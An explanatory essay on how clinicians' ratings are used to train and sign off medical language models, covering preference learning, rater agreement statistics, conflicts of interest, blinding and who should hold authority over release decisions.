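# Clinicians as raters of language models: who should judge whether a model is ready for clinical work

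## How clinicians' ratings are used to train and to approve a language model

Large language models are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. The companies that build these models pay doctors, psychologists and other licensed practitioners to judge the answers. Here, a practitioner is a person licensed to perform the clinical task that the model would perform or assist. A rater is anyone who scores or compares model answers, and a lay rater is one without clinical training.

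AI companies now do this work on a large scale. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians from a network of more than 260 have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, and their comments become scoring criteria. Microsoft says it has an outside panel of over 250 physicians for its Copilot Health product. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Meta compiled a clinical training dataset with help from more than 1,000 physicians.

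Developers use clinicians' judgements both to train models and as published evidence that a model is good enough to release. The same pool of clinicians often supplies both. For the update described in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 clinicians did one or more tasks, such as writing ideal answers to mental health prompts or rating the safety of the models' responses. OpenAI then reported, based on ratings by psychiatrists and psychologists, that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than the older GPT-4o. This overlap is not improper, but clinicians who share a view of good practice will probably approve of a model that has learned that view from them.

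### From a patient's question to a changed model

Suppose a 58-year-old man who takes tablets for high blood pressure tells a language model that his chest felt tight on the stairs yesterday. The feeling passed in a few minutes, and he asks whether it can wait until his routine appointment next week. The model writes two answers. Answer A explains that strained muscles often cause chest discomfort and suggests that he mention it at the appointment. Answer B warns that tightness during effort may come from the heart, urges him to see someone today, and tells him to call an ambulance if it comes back while he is resting. A physician reads both and picks B.

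Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that click to train a model towards answers that human raters prefer. The physician doesn't have to write anything, and Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the procedure into four steps: raters rank answers, the designers combine the rankings where several people judged the same answers, a reward model learns to predict the result, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

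Combining clinicians' rankings discards some of their views before training begins. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, had three physicians label each of 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions and took the majority vote as the clinicians' preference. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs. On the other 44.8%, the vote left out one physician's view.

The reward model is usually a language model with its output changed, so that it returns a single number for a question and an answer. Write r_A and r_B for the numbers it gives to answers A and B. Its prediction of the physician's choice is

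P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The left side is the probability that the rater prefers A, e is a constant of about 2.718, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, and to 95% if A scores 3 points higher. This is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, and medical work uses it unchanged. For example, *ProMedical* (2026), a paper on training medical models, starts from the same formula.

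If the reward model initially scores A at 0.8 and B at 0.3, it gives B, the physician's choice, a 38% probability of being preferred. The penalty for this pair is minus the logarithm of that probability, or 0.97, and training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over all the pairs. If B's score ends up 1.5 above A's, the probability rises to 82% and the penalty falls to 0.20. Because the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, adding 10 to both would not change it, so the scale has no fixed zero or pass mark.

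A dataset can record a physician's "preference" without any physician having compared two replies. *PrivMedChat* (2026) took replies that physicians had once written to patients and labelled them the preferred answers. It generated the rejected answers by prompting a small language model to behave as a non-expert and to avoid detailed differential diagnosis. A reward model can learn from such pairs to tell a doctor's prose from deliberately vague prose, which is much easier than choosing between two plausible pieces of advice.

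In the last step the language model itself changes. It writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a question from the training set and y is an answer the model writes to it. π is the model being trained, or more exactly the probabilities it gives to possible answers, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage. r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and E is the average over questions and answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for an answer to π_ref's, averaged over answers that π writes. The engineers choose β, a positive number that sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. A larger β keeps the model closer to π_ref but leaves it less room to raise its score.

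The second term is included because the reward model only approximates the physicians' judgements. If the physicians tended to favour answers that urge same-day care, a model trained without this term might learn to send every patient with a sore knee to the emergency department, because such answers would score well. With the term, training is meant to make the model more likely to write something like B, both to this man and to a woman who reports breathlessness on a hill. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* credits physicians' feedback with shaping "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician".

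Two variants are common. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs but needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against the frozen copy. Rubric-based rewards replace the preference with a written list of criteria for the question, such as "advises assessment today". Another language model usually scores each answer against this list.

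### How far raters agree

Using clinicians' ratings this way assumes that the label carries information about the answers. If another physician would have preferred the other answer, the label mostly reflects who happened to be rating. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different raters score the same answers, and its simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which they agree. OpenAI reported agreement of 71% to 77% for the mental health ratings.

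Raw percentages flatter, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Take two clinicians who sort 100 answers into acceptable and unacceptable. Each accepts 80 and rejects 20. They both accept 67 of the answers, both reject 7 and split on the other 26, so they agree on 74%. Had each accepted 80% of the answers without reading them, they would both have accepted 64% and both have rejected 4%, for an agreement of 68% by luck alone. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over luck that the raters achieved:

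kappa = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the same two clinicians had each accepted 50 answers instead of 80, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and the same 74% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.48. Agreement of 71% to 77% can therefore mean either weak or moderate reliability, depending on how often the clinicians found fault. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair".

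Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, corrected for chance, and Fleiss's kappa does the same for more than two. The three physicians in the study by Lyu and colleagues reached an overall kappa of 0.47. Their split votes imply that any two of them agreed about 70% of the time, a higher figure because it isn't corrected for chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with missing ratings and any number of raters, and on an ordered scale it can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. A negative value means that the raters disagree more than they would by chance. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which suits numerical scores, is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. At an ICC of 0.2, four-fifths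 of the variation comes from the raters and from noise. Values below 0.40 usually count as unacceptable, and Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, found values of 0.087 to 0.295 among three psychiatrists.

Even highly reliable ratings can be wrong, because clinicians can share a mistake. Coyne points out that agreement is a sensible check when raters are all trying to apply the same standard, but not when a developer has recruited them to represent a range of opinion.

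### What a preference leaves open

The physician who chose B decided which answer was better, but not whether B was acceptable, meaning fit for the patient to receive, let alone whether the system that wrote it may be used to advise patients. Announcements of new health models tend not to separate these questions, and readers can easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on the others.

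The votes collected in *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) show that the better of two answers can still be unacceptable. On the study's website, clinicians enter their own question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for A, B, a tie or neither. By November 2025 the site had 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians. In one case, the models had to interpret a microscope image of brain tissue. The clinician wrote, "Both are wrong." One model had misread the inclusions in the nerve cells and concluded that the patient had a herpes infection, and the other had mistaken the tissue for liver. A rater who could vote only for A or B would presumably have picked the first model, and the formula above would have raised its score.

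Lambert observes that models can still learn from a well-labelled pair in which both answers are wrong, so errors in the preferred answer may not matter much for training. They matter a good deal when someone offers the scores as evidence of safety. Wu and colleagues sorted the reasons that clinicians gave for 153 of their votes. About a third concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth accuracy. They warn that clinicians may favour answers that are persuasive but incorrect.

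To learn whether answers are acceptable, somebody has to judge each one against a standard rather than against another answer. OpenAI's clinicians did this when they marked mental health responses as desirable or undesirable, but the headline result was again a comparison, a fall of 39% to 52% in undesired responses. That figure doesn't show how many remain, and because the test conversations were deliberately hard, the remaining rate would not describe ordinary use either. A later exercise used a more useful standard, which was physicians' own answers. OpenAI asked physicians to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared their answers with the models'. Over 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated the newest model above the physicians. This is good evidence about the quality of written answers, but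 not about what patients do after reading them.

A model is ready for use when there is sufficient evidence that it is acceptably safe and useful in a named role, with its actual users and safeguards. Sign-off is the formal decision that it may be used in that role. The case of the man with the tight chest shows why the role is the most important part of the definition of readiness.

If he sees his doctor and the model only drafts the note of the visit, the likely failures are a missing detail, such as the tightness coming on with effort, or an invented examination finding. The doctor was in the room and can correct the draft, so sign-off depends on how many errors a busy doctor would miss when reading it. When the doctor instead asks the model which tests to order, she can still overrule it, but she is asking partly because she is unsure, and a confident wrong answer may persuade her. For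 this use, studies have to compare doctors' decisions with and without the model.

Once the man asks the model directly, no clinician reads the answer before he acts on it. He may not mention the blood pressure tablets, so the model has to ask about them unprompted. The most serious error is under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the patient's condition requires. OpenAI had physicians test its consumer health product before release and describes it as "supporting, not replacing" professional care. Medical Economics objects that support quickly becomes hard to distinguish from decision-making when patients use the tool to decide whether to drive to an emergency room at 11 p.m. This objection seems right, because the evidence has to cover how patients actually use the product as well as the developer's intended use.

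A system that acts alone would order the man's tests, change his prescription or close his case. Nobody would check its decisions before they affected him, so his safety would depend heavily on whether it recognised the cases it should hand to a human. Research systems are already moving in this direction. The model in *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (2025) directs the whole diagnostic process and calls on physicians for help along the way. Its training rewards correct answers more than incorrect ones, and among equally correct answers it gives a lower reward to strategies that asked physicians for more help. This saves doctors' time, but anyone deciding on sign-off, as officials had to in Utah's prescription pilot, would need to test separately whether such a system still asks for help when it should.

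## Why practitioners might, or might not, be given the decision

Suppose the physician who preferred answer B, which told the man with the tight chest to see someone today, works for a developer whose own staff prefer answer A. Whether the staff may overrule her depends on what her rating is for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for a rater, who can extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence, or hold authority. Coyne writes about training and finds that developers seldom explain which role they intend. The distinction applies equally well to sign-off.

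### Three roles for a rater

On the extension model, raters do what the designers would do if they had time to read every answer. If company policy is to urge same-day care for any chest symptom that comes on with effort, a physician rater's job is to apply that policy. Staff who think she has misapplied it have no reason to defer to her. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Its designers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing raters.

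A physician who supplies evidence can be right when the designers are wrong. Whether a particular patient needs an assessment today doesn't depend on company policy, and it would be irrational for the designers to disregard what she knows about it. Coyne treats the correctness of a medication dose as the same kind of question. Asking several experts helps, by an argument that dates back to the Marquis de Condorcet. If three physicians are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The gain shrinks if all three learned the same mistaken rule.

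Raters can also supply evidence about what other people think. If a developer wants to know whether the advice to call an ambulance alarms patients so much that they stop reading, it should ask a representative group of patients rather than three cardiologists. It should also keep the percentage who gave each answer, because it wants to know how opinions vary.

A rater with authority gives the designers a reason to act because of who she is, whether or not she has found a correct answer. This suits questions on which reasonable people keep disagreeing and which no independent standard can settle. In a hypothetical case, a developer can make its model more or less cautious. Of 1,000 people who report chest tightness, the cautious setting sends 600 to an emergency department and misses one serious heart problem, while the relaxed setting sends 250 and misses four. Physicians can estimate these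 figures. But the cautious setting leads to 350 extra visits, or about 117 for each additional problem it catches, and whether the extra visits are worth it is not a medical fact, because the answer depends on how to weigh some people's fear, lost wages and bills against other people's lives.

Coyne doubts that a developer can give someone authority over such a question merely by hiring them to rate answers. In Coyne's view, raters gain that authority when they are a random or representative sample of the population, a sort of "mini-legislature", and the designers consent to follow them.

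Each role calls for a different rating exercise. Applied to the man with the tight chest, Coyne's recommendations come to roughly this:

| | Extending the designers' judgement | Supplying evidence about facts | Holding authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | People who reliably apply the company's policy, whether or not they are clinicians | Physicians who know chest pain | A random, representative sample of the public |
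| Instructions | Which answer best fits our policy on urgent symptoms? | Given what you know, does this man need to see someone today? | How many needless visits should the model accept to avoid one missed heart problem? |
| Validation | Agreement with the designers' own labels, and among raters | Agreement among physicians | A check that the sample is representative; agreement is not the aim |
| Aggregation | Majority vote, with dissent treated as error | Usually a majority vote | A rule that is fair to those who lose; majority vote is the usual starting point |

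Using raters for both evidence and authority can defeat the purpose. A company that drops the physicians who disagree with its staff and then presents the rest as independent experts has mostly measured its own opinion. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer advertises its raters as experts or representatives but keeps control, so that responsibility for harm appears to pass to the raters. But evidence and authority can go together. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

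### The argument from expertise and accountability

The case for giving practitioners the final decision runs as follows:

1. Practitioners know how the task goes wrong.
2. They know the standard of care, meaning what a competent colleague would do for the same patient.
3. They answer for harm.
4. People with this knowledge and this accountability should decide whether a model is ready.

The claim that practitioners know how the task goes wrong is largely true. Gold's *This doctor is training AI to do her job* profiles Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who grades answers through Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train models for AI developers. Chiao draws her questions from decades of practice and phrases them both as a patient would and in the jargon of an intake form. She intervenes when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. But models also make mistakes that no colleague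 would make. Ruani's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist* describes a man who asked ChatGPT for a substitute for table salt (sodium chloride). ChatGPT recommended sodium bromide, and weeks later he was in hospital with bromide poisoning. When his clinicians repeated the question, they got the same recommendation. Clinicians could recognise the error once they had the patient in front of them, but few would have thought to include that question in a test.

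Practitioners know the standard of care too, although it developed around clinicians who can examine the patient. It offers less guidance on what a model should tell someone it can't examine, who may have no doctor to call. A model that fails to meet the standard might still leave people better off than they would be without it. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the legal scholar Hank Greely argues that AI should be compared with the care humans actually deliver, and that those promoting the AI should carry the burden of proof. The psychologist Robert Levenson asks how often terrible outcomes occur with bots and with human therapists. Practitioners may not know how often their own profession falls short of the good care they can recognize.

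Accountability is the weakest of the three claims about practitioners. A doctor who treats a patient can be sued or lose her licence, but it's hard to see what a doctor who rates answers at home would lose. Mercor's job posting *Physician (Generalist)* offers remote work as an independent contractor, on projects that may end early "depending on needs and performance". Such a rater will probably never learn what happened to the people who followed the advice she approved.

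OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), which introduces a panel of outside experts who advise the company, states, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." Coyne gives a reason to welcome this. If raters' verdicts were binding, the company would have grounds to disown the result, and perhaps nobody would answer for the harm.

However, a company that keeps the responsibility can also ignore the advice. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* relays a report that the council's eight members unanimously warned that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. OpenAI reportedly continued the work anyway. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the company postponed the launch indefinitely in March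 2026, partly because of internal concerns, but still planned to release the feature. Most of the council's members are researchers rather than practitioners, but a panel of psychiatrists with the same terms of reference would have had no more power to stop the feature.

A developer or regulator could make clinicians accountable in practice by requiring a named clinician to sign for each release, with the power to refuse and a penalty for negligence. Even then, the argument would depend on its last premise, which doesn't follow from the others. A physician's knowledge of how chest pain goes wrong makes her an excellent witness, but Coyne's account of authority requires her to represent the people who will ask the model about chest pain, and her knowledge doesn't make her their representative.

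Clinicians might get the authority to decide from another source. Coyne notes that governments create independent agencies and delegate decisions to them, so a legislature could let a clinical panel sign off on models. If patients fare better when clinicians decide, that is also a reason to let them. But this argument needs evidence that clinicians are good at judging whole systems, and skill at medicine isn't evidence of that.

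Medicines regulation separates expert advice from the authority to decide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, asks committees of mostly outside experts to vote, then makes its own decision. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* examined votes and decisions from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency followed its advisers in most cases. When they disagreed, it was more often the agency that favoured approval.

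### Judging a possible replacement

The American Medical Association and other professional bodies want more clinical oversight of chatbots. A sceptic will point out that their members may have a motive to find fault with a product that could take their work.

The most direct evidence comes from a Swedish study, *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025), in which 43 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists read pairs of replies to letters from a newspaper's advice column. The newspaper's experts had written one reply in each pair and GPT-4 the other, and the researchers had removed bullet points and similar signs of machine writing. The clinicians identified the author correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance. On a scale of 1 to 5, replies they believed an expert had written averaged 3.75 for scientific quality and 4.12 for emotional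 empathy, compared with 2.93 and 2.42 for replies they attributed to AI. Yet GPT-4's replies actually scored higher on emotional empathy than the experts' did.

This may reflect loyalty to colleagues, or the causation may run the other way. Nobody told the clinicians who had written each reply, so a clinician who found a reply warm and sound may have concluded for that reason that a human wrote it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign the authorship labels at random. Even a real preference for human experts could come from an honest belief that they give better advice.

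*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) found no such effect. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital rated models' answers to their own clinical dilemmas in two stages. In the first, they knew that a model had written the answers. In the second, which used new dilemmas, they did not know the source. Median satisfaction with the models' answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages and was unrelated to how resistant the physicians were to change. However, the physicians questioned the models themselves in the first stage, while researchers did so in the second. With five raters and that difference between the stages, the study could easily have missed a moderate bias.

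Surveys show that some clinicians feel threatened by AI, but not that this lowers their ratings of it. *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals’ Adoption* (Pye, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 201 psychology professionals in Britain's National Health Service, those who saw AI as a threat to their professional capabilities were less inclined to adopt it. How useful they thought AI was had a much stronger association with their inclination to adopt it. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 158 German medical students and clinicians and found no significant link between feeling threatened and expecting less of AI. Neither finding concerns how clinicians grade a model's answers.

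The obvious remedy is to hide who wrote each answer, but this can fail. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared ChatGPT with physicians on questions about medicines, all three blinded evaluators could reliably tell which answers were ChatGPT's. Editing the style of the answers, as the Swedish team did, may help.

The conflict also matters less for some ratings than for others. A physician choosing between two answers from the same model has no human competitor to favour. The motive can influence her only when she decides whether an answer is acceptable or a system is ready. Physicians who take on rating work are probably less hostile to AI than their colleagues. Chiao hopes that AI will take over the paperwork that keeps doctors from their patients.

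### Judging a paying client

Gold reports that work like Chiao's pays up to hundreds of dollars an hour. A clinician who wants another contract has a reason to be agreeable, which is the opposite of the incentive that fear of replacement creates.

The best evidence comes by analogy from drug approval. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. Members who served on advisory boards for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. If members without ties voted for the company 60% of the time, these odds ratios would correspond to 69% and 88%. Members who also had ties to the company's competitors did not differ significantly from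 members without ties.

Later evidence is less consistent. In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies and found mixed results for voting members, with some studies reporting no significant association between financial ties and votes. Members of the public who spoke at the meetings and had financial ties were consistently more favourable, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1, although people who already like a drug may be more likely to come and speak for it.

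None of these studies observed clinicians rating a model for the company that built it. If the pattern carries over, raters who depend on one developer are more of a concern than those who work for several through a company such as Mercor. But the intermediary can also have a conflict of interest. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a firm that sells training data to a developer and also evaluates its models has an incentive to design tests on which those models do well. The paper's example is Scale AI, which evaluated models from OpenAI and Cohere while both were its customers.

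The usual remedies concern the evaluator's contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose their conflicts of interest and refuse payments that depend on the result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) would require companies to pay for evaluations but not let them choose the evaluator. It also calls for research on when and how evaluators give way to pressure, which suggests that little is known about this. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that independent professionals should fill the gap between developers, who cannot credibly assess their own products, and regulators, who rarely have the expertise. The paper presents a method for doing this, which is a conflict of interest.

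There's no reason to expect the two conflicts to be the same size, so they may not cancel out. A panel that mixes fearful clinicians with dependent ones could produce a reassuring average that reflects their biases rather than the model's readiness.

### What patients can claim

The man bears the consequences if the model wrongly tells him to wait, and also if the model is unavailable and he has nobody else to ask. Franke Föyen and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 70% of people with mental illness lack adequate care. If a clinician approves a harmful model, newspapers may report the harm, but nobody will report on the people whom a rejected model would have helped. Even a clinician with no financial interest therefore has a reason to be too cautious.

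Surveys suggest that the public wants access to chatbots but doesn't trust companies to oversee them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites a survey in which one in four Americans preferred talking to a chatbot over a human therapist, but cautions that such answers reflect satisfaction rather than clinical benefit. In a British survey that Ruani cites, three-quarters of respondents wanted regulators rather than companies to handle oversight. Neither result shows whether the public wants clinicians to make the decision.

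Patients cannot tell a safe dose from a dangerous one, which is a good reason not to rely on them for evidence about doses, but they can still claim authority over trade-offs. Once physicians have estimated how many needless visits and missed heart problems each setting would cause, people who might have to live with the results can say which they prefer. They will not all agree. Someone with good insurance and a cardiologist may well choose differently from someone who would lose a day's pay by going to hospital.

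Finding people to speak for patients is difficult. By law, the FDA's drug committees include a consumer representative, and since 1991 the agency has also appointed a patient representative. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 committee meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the group had received money from the maker of the drug under review. The study did not examine whether the ties affected votes. But even a patient advocate with no industry ties, sitting among specialists, is very different from the random and representative group that Coyne describes.

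### Judging an answer and judging a system

A physician reads answers one at a time, but a model's readiness depends largely on how often it gives dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one health question in every 1,000. A physician who reads 300 answers chosen at random has a 74% chance of seeing no dangerous ones. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, a panel would have to read about 3,000 answers and find no dangerous ones. If 300 million people a week each ask one health question, a rate of one in 1,000 means 300,000 dangerous answers a week.

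Physicians can also be satisfied with a poorly supported answer. In the study by Ben Shitrit and colleagues, satisfaction did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature cited in the answers. A physician may reasonably judge advice without looking up its references, but the result supports the researchers' warning that satisfaction alone may be a poor way to validate a clinical tool.

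Practitioners can learn to evaluate systems, or work with people who already know how. A statistician who can choose which 3,000 answers to sample still can't tell which of them would hurt someone. Ruani therefore wants clinicians involved from the start of development, alongside ethicists, patient representatives and scholars of misinformation. The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, adds that the experts who assess an AI project's outcomes should come from outside it.

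Finding a fault takes much less evidence than ruling one out. A physician who shows that the model repeatedly tells people with chest tightness during exertion to wait a week has given sufficient reason to delay the release, but looking for such answers and finding none isn't sufficient reason to go ahead. Clinical expertise therefore gives practitioners a stronger claim to block a release than to approve one, provided they have to present the dangerous answers and not just say they disapprove.

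## Choosing the raters: specialists, generalists and patients

Clinicians can block a release by presenting dangerous answers only if they recognise those answers, and a licence doesn't guarantee that. A dermatologist who last treated chest pain as a student may legally advise a man whose chest felt tight on the stairs, but a developer would learn more from an emergency physician. The developer would have to ask the patient himself to find out whether he understands the advice.

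### Building a pool

A licence is the easiest qualification to check, because many regulators publish a register of licence holders, but it doesn't show what a clinician knows best. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five licensed physicians rated answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum, including one about gynaecological symptoms. Most of the five were still in specialist training, and their fields included general practice, dermatology, radiology and anaesthetics.

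Matching raters to questions by specialty is easier when the questions are narrow. *Large language models as sources of diabetic retinopathy patient education*, which tested answers about an eye disease caused by diabetes, used five physicians with backgrounds in ophthalmology and 5 to 15 years of experience. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of models that work inside electronic health records, relied mainly on generalists. Seven of its 11 clinicians, recruited through Stanford networks, worked in internal medicine alone, and an eighth combined it with hospital medicine. However, a specialist had already answered each case, so the clinicians only had to check that the test item reflected that answer, made clinical sense and posed no danger to the patient, which is easier for a generalist than judging a specialist question from scratch.

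It is hard to measure how much a close match improves ratings if nobody has recorded the raters' specialties. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), which analyzes physicians' ratings in OpenAI's main health test, had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they received, and it warns that this measure may be noisy.

A rater's country of practice matters because drug names, guidelines, emergency numbers and whether patients can see a cardiologist without a referral all vary by country. An American physician may not notice that an answer sends a British patient to a service that doesn't exist in Britain. A pool of raters that looks international can still be concentrated in a few places, as the best-documented example from outside medicine shows.

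*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA collected about 40,000 human preferences between model answers from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge answers to science questions, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. At least three people judged each pair of answers. They could search the web but could not use language models. Medical developers should adopt the same rule, because a physician who consults a chatbot is no longer an independent check on chatbots. Among the raters of general questions, 74% were in the United States or Britain. A medical pool with the same mix would know those two health systems much better than any others.

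The project also shows that the supplier can affect the ratings. Raters from one contractor, Scale AI, tended to express strong preferences, while raters from another, Translated, more often called an answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to be decisive, although Translated's raters may also have had easier questions. They report very high agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (a measure that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones). But they calculated it after keeping only the three ratings that agreed best for each pair of answers and discarding pairs on which even those three were far apart. A developer that reports agreement among its physicians should say whether it filtered its ratings this way.

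HelpSteer3 told raters to skip requests for medical advice, so its entry requirements can't be copied directly. Its predecessor, HelpSteer, used a method that is more transferable. Candidates took a training course and trial assignments, and only those who passed joined the project. For clinicians, a trial could mix sound answers with answers containing a planted error, such as advice to the man with the tight chest to take a double dose of his blood pressure tablets and wait a week. The developer would also have to count false alarms, because a candidate who objected to every answer would catch every planted error.

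### Hiding the source

Raters respond to who they think wrote an answer as well as to what it says. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, measured both effects in 1,454 American adults. Each person read one question from an online medical forum and one reply, and imagined being the patient. The researchers varied at random whether a physician or ChatGPT had written the reply, and also which of the two they named as its author. Average trust, on a scale of 1 to 5, came out as follows:

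| | Labelled "physician" | Labelled "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| A physician wrote it | 3.12 | 2.76 |

The physician label added 0.36 points to either kind of reply, and ChatGPT's text added 0.82 points under either label. Ratings of empathy and quality followed the same pattern. The researchers recruited 2,484 people and excluded those who failed checks, including one on whether they remembered the stated author. The groups that saw the chatbot label were about half the size of the others after these exclusions. If all the groups started out the same size, the checks removed far more people from the chatbot-label groups, which may have distorted the comparison.

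In the preregistered experiment *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people generally found advice more credible when researchers attributed it to a licensed nurse rather than to AI. But people who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent.

There is less evidence about physicians. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors' replies to 150 questions from HealthTap, a telemedicine website, with GPT-3's replies to the same questions. Three physicians who knew the source of each reply rated the AI's replies significantly lower than the doctors' for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians who did not know the source rated the two sets about equally. The researchers conclude that physicians are biased against AI. They may be right, but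 the two groups were different people, and the three who knew the source had already rated the AI's replies once. With so few raters, one or two harsh physicians could account for much of the gap.

Hiding the source is still sensible, but deleting sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence" isn't enough. The evaluators in the German study *Human vs. artificial intelligence* still recognised ChatGPT's answers after this was done. Length alone was a strong clue, since ChatGPT's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had 77. An editor could bring the answers to a similar length and format, but the raters would then be judging text that no patient will see. An easier precaution is to ask raters who they think wrote each answer and report the scores separately for each guess. Franke Föyen and colleagues asked this in the Swedish study of psychological advice and found that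 about 94% of the clinicians preferred the advice they believed came from an expert.

### Whether experience helps

More experienced clinicians should find more errors, and the German study is one of the few to compare raters with different levels of experience. Doctors at a university hospital in Hannover had sent 70 questions about medicines to its drug information centre. Three evaluators compared the centre's replies with replies from ChatGPT 3.5 and recorded whether each reply contained wrong information.

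| Evaluator | Experience | Errors in ChatGPT's replies | Errors in physicians' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 year, internal medicine and toxicology | 32 of 70 (45.7%) | 4 of 70 (5.7%) |
| Advanced | 4 years, internal medicine | 23 of 70 (32.9%) | 5 of 70 (7.1%) |
| Expert | 23 years, clinical pharmacology | 39 of 70 (55.7%) | 12 of 70 (17.1%) |

The researchers say that detection rates reflected expertise. The expert did find the most errors, but the beginner found nine more faulty ChatGPT replies than the advanced evaluator did. All three evaluators co-wrote the study, and there was only one at each level, so the table can't separate the effect of experience from that of temperament or specialty. The beginner's training in toxicology may have helped more than three extra years on a general ward would have.

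No one prepared an answer key, so the expert may have found more real errors or may have been stricter. The evaluators sometimes counted an omission as an error, and a stricter evaluator could count many more of these. Their agreement on which replies contained errors was low (Krippendorff's alpha 0.49). They agreed almost completely on which reply was better (0.94), and the beginner was about as useful as the expert for that judgment.

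If this pattern holds elsewhere, a developer could use junior doctors to compare answers of very different quality and save its specialists for finding errors. To test this, researchers would need perhaps ten clinicians at each level and a set of answers with known errors. They would also need a better model, because comparisons become harder when both answers are good.

### What lay raters miss

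Some of ChatGPT's errors in Hannover would have worried any doctor. It described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. A patient who had never heard of Actrapid would have no reason to doubt this.

Shekar and colleagues tested how lay people respond to such answers. Four physicians judged the accuracy of GPT-3's 150 replies, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. In the main experiment, 96 people recruited online each read ten questions with replies, without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI replies valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'. Their average trust in the three groups, in the same order, was 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85 out of 5. They said they would be about as likely to follow the low-accuracy advice (3.85) as the doctors' (3.68).

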